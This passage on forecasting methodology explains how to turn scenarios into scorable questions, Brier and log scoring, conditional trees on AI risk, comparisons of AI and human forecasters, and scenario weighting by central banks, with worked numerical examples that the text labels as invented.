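Authors lose this defence when they judge likelihood anyway, by calling one scenario plausible, dropping another as implausible, or telling reporters which one they favour. The objections then limit only the kind of number they can honestly give. When the list of possible futures is incomplete, the probabilities of a few scenarios shouldn't add up to 100%, but authors can still give probabilities for measurable outcomes. They can give a rough upper or lower limit for rare events and a range where there is disagreement. Readers who control the outcome need its probability under each of their choices.

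The UK Government Office for Science had good reasons not to assign probabilities to its five AI scenarios, which overlap and leave out any government response. It could still have given a rough chance that AI in 2030 would reach each of the five scores on the office's capability scale, assuming no new policies, with a range wherever its experts disagreed. If the office feared headlines about, say, a one-in-ten chance of AI that outperforms experts at almost everything, officials could have kept the figures inside government, dated them, and compared them with events in 2030.

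## Turning scenarios into questions that can be scored

The UK Government Office for Science's five AI scenarios overlap, so nobody can divide 100% probability among them. A team can remove such overlaps before publishing its scenarios. It can also write questions about the next year or two whose answers will help tell the scenarios apart. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) argued that scenarios show too much of the future to guide a decision and single forecasts show too little. They recommended that American policymakers use *question clusters*, which are groups of short-term questions tied to a long-term scenario.

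RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have since described a procedure of this kind, called integrated strategic forecasting. Analysts write scenarios in the usual way, then list the forces that would drive each one and the signals that would show those forces at work. They turn the most informative signals into forecasting questions and use the forecasts to revise the scenarios. If the answer to a question surprises them, they also re-examine the assumptions behind the scenarios.

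### From a story to a set of weights

Suppose a British team is writing scenarios about AI and jobs in 2030. It picks two facts that people will be able to check. One is whether most members of a named panel agree, in January 2031, that AI can do most of what a remote office worker does. The other is whether the official quarterly unemployment rate reached 8% at any time in 2030. The team can then define scenarios that don't overlap:

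- **Slowdown:** the panel says no, and unemployment stays below 8%.
- **Growth:** the panel says yes, and unemployment stays below 8%.
- **Job losses:** the panel says yes, and unemployment reaches 8%.
- **Anything else:** every other outcome, such as mass unemployment after a banking crisis, or a panel that never meets.

Exactly one of these must happen, so the team can give them probabilities that add up to 100%. It chooses 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%. The last figure is the team's estimate of the chance that none of its three scenarios happens.

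The team now needs an early sign that is much more probable in some scenarios than in others. It chooses rising unemployment over rising spending on AI, which could easily happen in every scenario. The team then writes a question that passes Howard's clairvoyance test: "Will the Office for National Statistics' first estimate of unemployment for October to December 2027 be at least one percentage point above its first estimate for the same months of 2026?" The team names the office's own release as the source, and a substitute in case the office stops publishing the figure.

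Each member privately writes down the chance of a "yes" in each scenario, because members who hear a confident colleague first may copy that number. The team then takes the median. The results in the table are all invented for this example.

| Scenario | Weight now | Chance of "yes" in this scenario | Weight × chance | Weight after "yes" | Weight after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 40% | 10% | 4.00% | 18% | 46% |
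| Growth | 35% | 15% | 5.25% | 24% | 38% |
| Job losses | 15% | 60% | 9.00% | 40% | 8% |
| Anything else | 10% | 40% | 4.00% | 18% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 22.25% | 100% | 100% |

The team revises the weights using Bayes' rule. To find a scenario's new weight after a "yes", it multiplies the old weight by the chance of a "yes" in that scenario, then divides by the sum of these products for all four scenarios. For Job losses this is 9.00 / 22.25, or about 40%. After a "no", the team does the same with the chances of a "no", and the weight on Job losses falls to 8%.

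The total of 22.25% is the team's probability that unemployment will rise by a point, and it can be checked in early 2028, well before anyone can judge the scenarios. A rival who looked only at past unemployment figures might have said 10%. If unemployment does rise by a point, the result favours the team's forecast over the rival's by about 2.2 to one. If it doesn't, the result favours the rival's by about 1.2 to one.

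The team can adjust its weights before the answer is known. If good forecasters have raised the chance of a "yes" to 50% by mid-2027, the weight on Job losses should be halfway between 40% and 8%, or about 24%. Scoblic and Tetlock consider this the most important advantage of question clusters over the lists of warning signs that intelligence agencies have kept since the 1960s, because a warning sign is useful only once somebody has seen it.

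The team could easily count the same news twice. If it asked a similar question about the next quarter and again applied the 60% and the other chances in the table, a second "yes" would raise the probability of Job losses from 40% to 66%. But unemployment that was high in December will probably be high in March in any scenario, so the second answer adds almost no evidence. The team has to estimate how probable the second "yes" is in each scenario, given the first. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend choosing varied questions, much as investors hold varied shares.

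Their own example shows how hard it is to choose good signs. They took four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, named Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding, and suggested questions that would give early notice of Triumphant China. One was whether China's economy would grow by more than ten percent in 2023, and it grew by about five percent. If a forecaster had given growth above ten percent a 10% chance on the way to Triumphant China and a 1% chance otherwise, the "no" would have multiplied the odds of Triumphant China by only 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. A "yes" would have multiplied them by ten, but there was little reason to expect one.

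### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed his score in 1950. For a forecast that covers several possible outcomes, the formula is

Brier score = (q₁ − o₁)² + (q₂ − o₂)² + … + (qₙ − oₙ)²

where each q is the probability given to an outcome, and each o is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. For yes-or-no questions many researchers, including Friedman and colleagues, count only the gap for "yes", which gives half as large a figure.

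The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good recommended in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened:

log score = ln(q of the actual outcome)

A perfect forecast again scores 0, but all others are negative, and higher is better.

In the growth example with four bands, the equally weighted set gave probabilities of 0.267, 0.150, 0.317 and 0.267, and actual growth was in the third band. The set's Brier score is 0.267² + 0.150² + (0.317 − 1)² + 0.267² = 0.63, and its log score is ln(0.317) = −1.15.

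| Forecast | Probability of the actual band | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A alone | 0.05 | 1.44 | −3.00 |
| Scenario B alone | 0.70 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
| Scenario C alone | 0.20 | 1.14 | −1.61 |
| Equally weighted set | 0.317 | 0.63 | −1.15 |
| Rival, 0.25 for each band | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.39 |

The set narrowly beats the rival on both scores. Scenario B alone would have done far better, and scenario A alone far worse.

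Some plausible-looking scores reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes rain has a 70% chance, and the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). Saying 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Saying 100% gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

Squaring the gap removes this temptation. Let p be what the forecaster believes and q what the forecaster says. On a yes-or-no question, the expected Brier score, counting only the gap for "yes", is

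p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the second term, p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The first term is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster whose belief is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.25 if they say 50%, and 0.30 if they say 100%. The same algebra works for any number of outcomes when applied to each one separately.

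For the log score, the proof relies on the fact that ln(x) is never greater than x − 1. By reporting q₁ to qₙ instead of the believed p₁ to pₙ, the forecaster expects to gain

p₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + … + pₙ ln(qₙ/pₙ) ≤ p₁(q₁/p₁ − 1) + … + pₙ(qₙ/pₙ − 1) = (q₁ + … + qₙ) − (p₁ + … + pₙ) = 0

because both sets of probabilities add up to one. So no misreport can have a better expected score than the truth. (Both proofs assume the forecaster wants a good average score. In a contest that rewards only the winner, a bold guess may still pay.)

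A forecaster who gives an event zero probability and then sees it happen gets a Brier score of 2 at worst, but a log score of minus infinity. Many people find the log score too harsh, since a single typing error could ruin a forecaster's record. But the difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The set's lead over the rival is −1.15 − (−1.39) = 0.24, and e^0.24 is 1.27, the factor calculated earlier. Adding up log scores over many independent questions therefore also adds up evidence.

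The log score can also show how useful a question will be before anyone knows the answer. If the British team believes its own weights, it expects a log score of −1.25 for its forecast of which scenario will occur. Learning the answer to the unemployment question first would raise the expected score to −1.16. The question would remove about 7% of the team's uncertainty on average, which is a lot for a single question.

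### Looking for the most informative questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tried to find such questions systematically. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They ultimately wanted to know whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

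Each interviewee first gave a probability for that outcome. They then named an event, often one that could happen by 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate. They said what the estimate would become if the event happened. Next they imagined that it had happened and named a later event, and so on through the century. The result is a *conditional tree*, in which each branch shows how much one event would raise or lower the probability of the next.

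The experts seldom described events precisely enough to score, so the researchers wrote precise criteria. For the worry that AI systems would take over administrative decisions, one criterion was that the systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. They wrote 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters how probable some of these events were and how each answer would change their view of the extinction risk. They also took ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms for comparison.

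McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that its answer would be expected to remove. Nine of the thirteen questions they tested from the trees outscored all ten platform questions. The best question from the trees, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%, while the best platform question scored 0.28%. On average, questions from the trees were nine times as informative among those due by 2030 and eleven times among those due between 2050 and 2070, though with so few questions and raters the latter result could easily be chance.

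People differ on how informative a question is. The researchers also surveyed eleven experts, who were all more worried about AI than the superforecasters.

| Event | Share of uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Share removed, experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems restrict many people's money, movement or votes by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050, at a cost of over $5 million | 1.59% | 3.00% |
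| No general AI that passes tests of alignment exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

A scenario team of only worried experts would therefore choose different early signs from a team of sceptics, and each team might find the other's answers irrelevant. A team that includes both can at least look for questions that both groups find informative.

Even skilled forecasters struggled with the task. At first, many of their answers implied that a warning sign and extinction were more probable together than extinction was by itself, which is impossible. For example, a forecaster who gives a warning sign a 50% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the sign appears, can't also give extinction a 2% chance overall, because the first two numbers already put it at 5% or more. A team that writes its numbers into a table like the British one will catch such errors, because the weights won't add up.

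### Whether the combination improves accuracy

Nobody has yet shown that tying scored questions to scenarios makes forecasts more accurate. Scoblic and Tetlock argued for the approach but did not test it, and RAND and Metaculus describe their method as exploratory. RAND has since closed its forecasting programme, leaving an archive of 298 scored questions. McCaslin and colleagues measured how much forecasters *expected* to change their minds, not whether they would be right to do so. The team suggests checking this once its questions start to resolve in 2030.

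The closest thing to a test used an AI system and covered much shorter periods. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had the system forecast 500 questions due by the end of 2025, both directly and after researching and forecasting three to five narrower, related questions. With the subquestions, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and this method scored better in 94% of random resamplings of the questions.

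That is encouraging but not conclusive. The system did its extra research two days after the original research, so it may have found newer news, and more research of any kind might have helped as much as subquestions. A gain on questions due within ten weeks is also weak evidence about scenarios for 2050. A better test would be to give two groups of planners the same scenarios, ask only one group to write down early signs and forecast them, and compare the groups' scores on other questions some years later.

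The journal *Foresight* reprinted Scoblic and Tetlock's article in 2021 with six commentaries, including one by Paul Goodwin, whose doubts about forecasting rare events were described earlier. Several commentators objected that probabilities suit risks, such as those an insurer can count, but perhaps not deep uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds or even all the possibilities. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) replied to all six in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*

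The British team's table shows where this objection is strongest. Forecasters can test their skill at predicting next year's unemployment against a long record, but no such record exists for the claim that unemployment has a 60% chance of rising early on the way to Job losses. If the team had said 30%, a "yes" would have raised the weight on Job losses from 15% to 25% instead of 40%. The team can only guess at this probability, and it won't learn whether the guess was good until after 2030.

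This is a reason to publish the conditional probabilities along with the weights, so that readers can substitute their own. It doesn't justify leaving them out, because a planner who treats rising unemployment as a sign of the Job losses scenario has already assumed that the two are linked. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) claim less for combining scenarios with forecasting than Scoblic and Tetlock did. They want American intelligence analysts to use forecasting to support scenario planning and their other established methods, not to replace them.

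### What scoring has made visible

A record of numerical forecasts can reveal overconfidence. In Tetlock's early work, events that political experts called 100% certain happened only about 80% of the time.

The Good Judgment Project, whose forecasts Friedman and colleagues analysed, was Tetlock's team in four tournaments that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that IARPA supported five university teams and asked questions such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Tetlock's team studied over a million forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, report that some people were consistently more accurate than others, and that suitably weighted averages of the crowd's forecasts were more accurate still. Scoblic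 and Tetlock add that the top performers scored 30% better than career CIA analysts who could read classified information. Without scores, IARPA could not have discovered that it could learn from volunteers.

Scoring has since made it possible to track a different contest, between professional forecasters and AI systems. Metaculus regularly compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions that resolve within months. The score is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question for each season.

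| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the AI team gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the gap was about 0.25%, and if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time.

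*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the spring, the professionals did better than the AI team on 64% of the questions, but the AI team's wins were often by larger margins. Counting only wins would have made the professionals seem far ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate benchmark, reached a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). Alexander goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), saying that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions. He adds that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to less ordinary questions, and he lists conditional questions first among these. Scenario planners need conditional questions most, since every figure in the third column of the British team's table is a conditional forecast.

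Scoring has also revealed biases in crowd forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. But Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports in Hayadan that the crowds overestimated the chances of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. Scenario writers who take probabilities from these platforms for stories about war or AI should probably lower them a little.

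### Questions written and graded by machine

Writing good questions is slow work, which McCaslin and colleagues name as the main drawback of their method. Machines can now do much of it. Bosse and colleagues gave AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and had them propose questions, search the web, and write exact criteria and deadlines. Other agents then checked each question for ambiguity, difficulty and whether a machine could find the answer. Of 14,073 questions, 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates.

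The researchers estimate that about 4% of the surviving questions were unanswerable as written, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. Outside forecasters judged a sample of 149 a little less favorably, accepting about three-quarters, calling 17% trivial or dull, and rejecting 8% as flawed.

Three AI agents then looked up the answer to each question, and a fourth from another company stepped in when they disagreed. A human expert checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four errors. Two answers were incorrect, and two questions should have been cancelled because the named source never published the data. The expert took 13 minutes per question on average, so a person would have needed about 325 hours for the full set.

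The agents tended to make mistakes when they had to establish that something had not happened and no newspaper would have reported it either way, for example that a government had not added five names to a sanctions list. They also struggled with databases that require a user to fill in a form. Scenario planners who want machines to grade their early signs should therefore choose sources that publish a plain figure on a fixed date.

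Bosse and colleagues also noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". A planner who treats government announcements as evidence that a scenario has begun will often be too early.

### What one result can show

A single event gives little evidence of a forecaster's skill, even with a proper score. Suppose some events each have a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster gets the worse score whenever an event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The better forecaster has only a 65% chance of being ahead after ten unrelated questions, and an 84% chance after a hundred. It typically takes about 107 questions for the evidence to favor the better forecaster by ten to one.

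The same is true of a scenario set. The planning body beat its rival, 0.63 against 0.75, on one year's result, and would have lost if growth had been between 0 and 2%. This is another reason to break scenarios into many questions, as long as the questions are different enough to count separately.

### What resolvable questions leave out

Scoblic and Tetlock write that "Will I fall in love?" is not a forecasting question, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" is. A question precise enough to pass the clairvoyance test can miss part of what the original question asked, since a person can fall in love without marrying Jane Smith, or marry her without falling in love. Similarly, policymakers want to know how far China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, while forecasters can estimate the chance that a naval skirmish will kill at least two Americans by December.

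The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, used its forecasting platform, Foretell, to try to connect broad scenarios to questions that can be scored. CSET's *Future Indices* describes how the group chose several measurable quantities related to an idea too vague to forecast, such as tension between the United States and China, and combined the forecasts. Any one quantity may be a poor measure of the idea, but several are less likely to be wrong in the same way.

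It also helps to start with what experts fear and then look for something measurable. McCaslin and colleagues classified existing platform questions and found that 7% concerned harm from AI and 12% concerned alignment, or whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each topic made up 20% of the questions from their interviews. Of 31 alignment ideas that experts raised, only two were mostly or wholly captured by an existing question. The platforms had neglected many important questions that could have been asked.

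A team could forecast every question in its cluster accurately and still be wrong about what the answers mean for 2050. Planners therefore still need the written scenario, with its account of causes, so that others can challenge how it connects the answers to 2050.

### Scores that arrive too late

*Long range subjective probability* scored forecasts about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, some made by experts in 1988. The last of these could not be scored until 2022, 34 years later. During that wait, a poor forecaster could have advised several governments without being found out. The Forecasting Research Institute's extinction question on Metaculus closes on 1 July 2100.

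Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters do little better than chance when they look more than three to five years ahead. McCaslin and colleagues note that most studies of forecasting cover two years or less, so they give little evidence that forecasts for 2050 are informative.

Questions about early signs are a partial solution, since they will give the British team its first score in 2028. A poor record on these questions is a reason to trust a forecaster less on the later ones, although a good record does not guarantee skill at longer range.

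Another reply is *reciprocal scoring*, which Tetlock and his co-authors proposed in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022). Two groups of careful forecasters work on the same distant question without talking to each other, and each earns a reward for predicting the other's answer. If the groups can't signal to each other, each group's best guess about the other's answer is often the answer the evidence supports. Researchers can score the predictions within days, but the score measures agreement, and two groups that read the same books may make the same mistake.

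### How an ignorant forecaster can look calibrated

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be.

A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can't be sure of passing a calibration test. An opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random, so the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing the forecast.

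In a simple version of the method, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a record for each figure. It can't have rained less often than forecast after forecasts of 0%, or more often than forecast after forecasts of 100%. So there is either a figure whose record is exactly right or a pair of neighbouring figures, say 30% and 40%, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. If a figure's record is exactly right, the forecaster uses it again. Otherwise, the forecaster picks one of the pair at random, with odds chosen so that, whether or not it rains, any increase in one figure's error is on average almost cancelled by a decrease in the other's. After thousands of days, each figure the forecaster has used often is right to within about 10 percentage points.

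The economist Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to every test that is decided after a fixed number of days and that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass. This looks like a serious problem for scoring scenarios, because it seems that no record could distinguish a forecaster who knows the probabilities from one who has only found a way to pass the test.

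But calibration is only part of a good score. Bosse and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Refinement measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, and uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen overall. About 29% of the 1,499 questions resolved "yes". Someone who said 29% every time would have had perfect calibration but no refinement, for a Brier score of 0.207. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.013, but its refinement of 0.085 made its forecasts much more useful and gave it a better Brier score of 0.134.

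Comparing forecasters with each other can also expose an ignorant forecaster who has arranged to look calibrated. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test based on their relative likelihoods, which is the Bayes factor, will identify that person unless the other ends up making nearly the same forecasts. The test works because an ignorant forecaster whose forecasts differ can't arrange to give the actual outcomes as much probability as the informed one does.

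Forecasters can adjust later probabilities to make up for earlier errors only if they make a long run of similar forecasts and learn each result before making the next. A planning body that publishes a hundred probabilities on a single day can't do this. If it also publishes a simple baseline forecast, such as one based on how often similar events have happened in the past, readers can see whether its scenarios added anything to the historical record.

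## Testing scenarios that came without probabilities

Most published scenarios have no probabilities and no questions that can be scored, and readers can't work out afterwards what probabilities the writers would have given. Readers can still test parts of the work. Some scenarios come with a model that calculates results from assumptions, such as hospital admissions from vaccination rates, and the model's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the assumptions come true.

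### Separating the model's error from the scenario's

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, imagine an airline that projects its earnings if travel grows by 2% and if it grows by 5%. Travel then grows by 3%. If earnings differ from both projections, the model may be poor, or the gap may only reflect the difference in travel. Howerton and Lessler, who study epidemics, split the gap in two:

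P(s) − O(a) = [P(s) − O(s)] + [O(s) − O(a)]

observed gap = model error + scenario error

P(s) is the model's projection under the scenario's conditions, and O(a) is the outcome under the conditions that actually occurred. O(s) is the outcome that would have followed if the scenario's conditions had occurred. Nobody can observe O(s), so researchers have to estimate both errors.

Suppose health officials project 10,000 hospital admissions if 70% of older people accept a vaccine, and 17,000 if only 40% do. Then 60% accept it, and hospitals admit 10,000 people. Suppose also that every additional ten percentage points of coverage really prevents 2,000 admissions.

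| | 70% scenario | 40% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Projected admissions | 10,000 | 17,000 |
| Admissions that would have followed | 8,000 | 14,000 |
| Actual admissions, at 60% coverage | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Model error | +2,000 | +3,000 |
| Scenario error | −2,000 | +4,000 |
| Observed gap | 0 | +7,000 |

The projection for 70% matched the actual admissions only because two errors cancelled out. The model's projection was a quarter too high, but fewer people accepted the vaccine than the scenario assumed, which raised actual admissions by the same amount. Howerton and Lessler say that such a model gets "the right answer, but for the wrong reason". They recommend adding the sizes of the two errors, which gives a total error of 4,000 admissions instead of zero.

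They argue that model error matters most, because people use the projections to make decisions. An official considering a campaign to raise coverage from 40% to 70% would have expected it to prevent 7,000 admissions, when it would have prevented 6,000.

The simplest way to estimate model error is to judge only the scenarios whose conditions turned out close to reality and ignore the remaining difference. In the example, 70% is the closest scenario, so this method would find no error. A strict definition of "close" may leave no scenarios to judge, while a loose one counts errors that came from the conditions as model error.

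Two better methods need many cases with different coverage, such as projections for every American state. In the first, researchers rerun the model with each state's actual coverage and compare the results with actual admissions. They then fit a curve of error against coverage and use it to estimate the error at 40% and 70%. In the second, they use actual admissions in all the states to estimate what would have happened at 40% and 70%, and subtract those estimates from the projections.

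Howerton and Lessler tried all three methods on simulated epidemics, where they could calculate what would have happened under any conditions. They simulated outbreaks in 50 places, each with vaccination coverage between 30% and 50%. Ten models projected the size of every outbreak at 30% and at 50% coverage. The models had errors in how fast the infection spread and how much uneven mixing among people affected it.

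Judging only the closest scenario gave biased results at both coverage levels, and the bias was larger in places where actual coverage was further from the scenario. In some places the model's own error and the error from the coverage mismatch cancelled, so a poor projection looked good. In others a nearly perfect projection looked poor. The other methods were more accurate but far from perfect. For each model and scenario, Howerton and Lessler compared the estimated spread of errors with the true one. A standard test found no significant difference in 14 of 20 comparisons for the error-curve method and in 10 of 20 for the estimated-outcomes method. The estimated-outcomes method also required knowing how fast the infection spread in each place. Its mistakes shifted every model's error by the same amount, so it still measured the differences between models correctly.

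These conditions were easy because the data were perfect and the models had roughly the same structure as the simulated epidemic. In real life, modellers who rerun a model already know what happened and may be tempted to improve on what they would have projected. Howerton and Lessler suggest that modellers publish in advance a simple formula that gives the projection for any value of the scenario's condition.

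Modellers can also attribute a model's error to the scenario's conditions. In 2009 Romer and Bernstein assumed the same starting point for the American economy with and without a stimulus, and it turned out to be worse than they thought. This excuses part of their error if the starting point was a condition, but if it was part of the model, the model was wrong. Howerton and Lessler recommend settling such questions when designing the scenarios, which would make it harder to choose the answer that favours the model later.

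Few scenarios about politics or AI can be tested this way. Britain will have only one 2030, so nobody can compare fifty versions of it. The UK Government Office for Science also didn't publish a formula linking AI adoption to unemployment that others could rerun. Even where the method works, it tests only what would follow from the conditions, not how likely the conditions were.

### Weights taken from someone else's forecast

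Readers can estimate how likely a scenario's conditions were by borrowing probabilities from another forecaster. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for doing this. The method starts with a *reference distribution*, an existing forecast that gives a probability for every outcome of a quantity such as growth. It treats each scenario as a distribution too, and looks for the scenario weights that make the weighted mixture as similar as possible to the reference.

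The method measures similarity with a thought experiment. A coin toss selects either the mixture or the reference, and a number is drawn from the selected distribution. A judge who knows both distributions sees only the number and states how probable it is that each was the source. The method chooses the mixture for which the judge puts the most probability, on average, on the wrong source. This average is at most 50%, which it reaches only if the mixture and the reference are identical.

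In July 2026 Bank of England staff applied the method to the three scenarios that the Bank had published in April without a central forecast. *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses as its main reference the Decision Maker Panel, a survey that asks British firms how probable different rates of inflation are. The mixture that best matched the firms' answers for the year ahead gave just under two thirds of the weight to Scenario B, about a third to Scenario C and almost none to Scenario A. By the staff's measure, this mixture covered 99% of the risks in the middle of the firms' distribution and on either side, compared with only 87 to 89% without Scenario C.

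One third is a surprisingly large weight for Scenario C, since Alan Taylor had placed it far out in the tail. The weight reflects the substantial chance that the firms gave to high inflation, whatever their reasons, because Scenario C was the only one of the three in which inflation went so high. It is not the probability that Scenario C will happen. A firm that expected high wage settlements and cheap oil would also have added to C's weight.

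Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, who developed the method, explain in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) that the weights are true probabilities only if a single model produced both the scenarios and the reference, and the scenarios' assumptions cover every possibility without overlapping. The Bank's three scenarios don't meet the second condition, since Taylor had counted nine combinations of the same assumptions.

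The tiny weight on Scenario A may also be misleading, because inflation peaked at almost the same rate in A and B, which made them hard to tell apart. Adrian and colleagues warned in their 2025 paper that when two scenarios are nearly the same, an unadjusted version of the method gives one of them no weight, and a small change in the data can switch which one. They add a slight penalty to discourage this. Even with the penalty, a weight near zero may show only that A added little that B did not already cover.

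Brignone and colleagues also matched the interest rates implied by the scenarios to a reference from financial options. This time Scenario C received two fifths of the weight, and A and B shared the rest. They say that policymakers' view of the risks may differ from the reference, and that policymakers may weight the scenarios differently for reasons the statistics leave out.

Suppose someone scores the inflation mixture when the figures for spring 2027 come out. The mixture is almost identical to the firms' distribution, so it will get almost the same score. A good score would show that the firms had judged inflation well. The more closely the mixture matches the firms' distribution, the less its score depends on what the Bank believed. The staff did not claim to have found the committee's own probabilities.

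The choice of reference can matter a lot. In December 2007, staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington gave policymakers a central forecast for the US economy and several alternatives. In one, called Credit Crunch, banks cut their lending and the economy shrank by 0.4% in 2008. Adrian and colleagues matched these scenarios to two references from the same month. One came from staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who were in daily contact with Wall Street, and the other from a national survey of professional forecasters.

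| | New York Fed staff | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the economy would shrink | 25% | 7% |
| Weight on Credit Crunch | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| What the scenarios lacked | More severe outcomes | More optimistic outcomes |

The recession that followed was worse than Credit Crunch, so a weight of 0.24 suggests foresight and a weight of 0.01 suggests complacency. But the Washington staff wrote the same scenarios in both cases. The weights differ because the New York staff showed more foresight than the surveyed forecasters. Even 0.24 understates the New York staff's concern, because the method let no scenario outweigh the central forecast, and Credit Crunch had reached that limit. The reference matters in calmer times too: for December 2018, the central forecast received 48% of the weight against one reference and 87% against another.

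Adrian and colleagues recommend reporting the weights under each reference and treating their spread as a range. For Credit Crunch, the range would have been 0.01 to 0.24, which shows how much the weight depends on the reference but isn't very useful.

Someone who weights an old set of scenarios today can also choose a reference forecast already known to have done well. In their 2025 paper, the same researchers used a reference that the New York Fed had reconstructed for 2007 with a method invented years later, and the Credit Crunch scenario received a weight of 0.08. In their 2026 paper, they called applying a later method to 2007 inappropriate and used only forecasts that existed at the time. Anyone borrowing weights should follow that rule, because otherwise they are again matching scenarios to outcomes after the event, by a more technical method.

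The method is easier to justify when planners use it to look for gaps before the outcome is known. The 2025 paper adds an artificial *backstop* scenario, centred on the others but spread widely enough to reach their extremes. A large weight on the backstop suggests that the written scenarios have missed something. It received a weight of 0.27 for December 2007 and 0.08 for December 2018. Planners could run this check on draft scenarios and add another to fill any gap, although they will only find risks that the reference includes.

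### Using a detailed story as a measuring stick

If a scenario is precise enough, readers can measure how far events have departed from it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario gives test scores, revenues and computing power for particular dates, and has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races ahead. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and said that their goal was predictive accuracy.

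*AI 2027* gave its story as a whole no probability, and any realistic figure for so many details together would have been tiny. But a note added in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that its median estimates had been somewhat later. So it had considered AGI more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of that year, which many readers would not have guessed from the title.

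In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in AI 2027, which they had helped write, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario, instead of marking each prediction right or wrong, and put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| | The story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
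| Leading company's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The bug-fixing score was the clearest miss. It was 72% when the story came out and rose 2.5 points, compared with 13 in the story.

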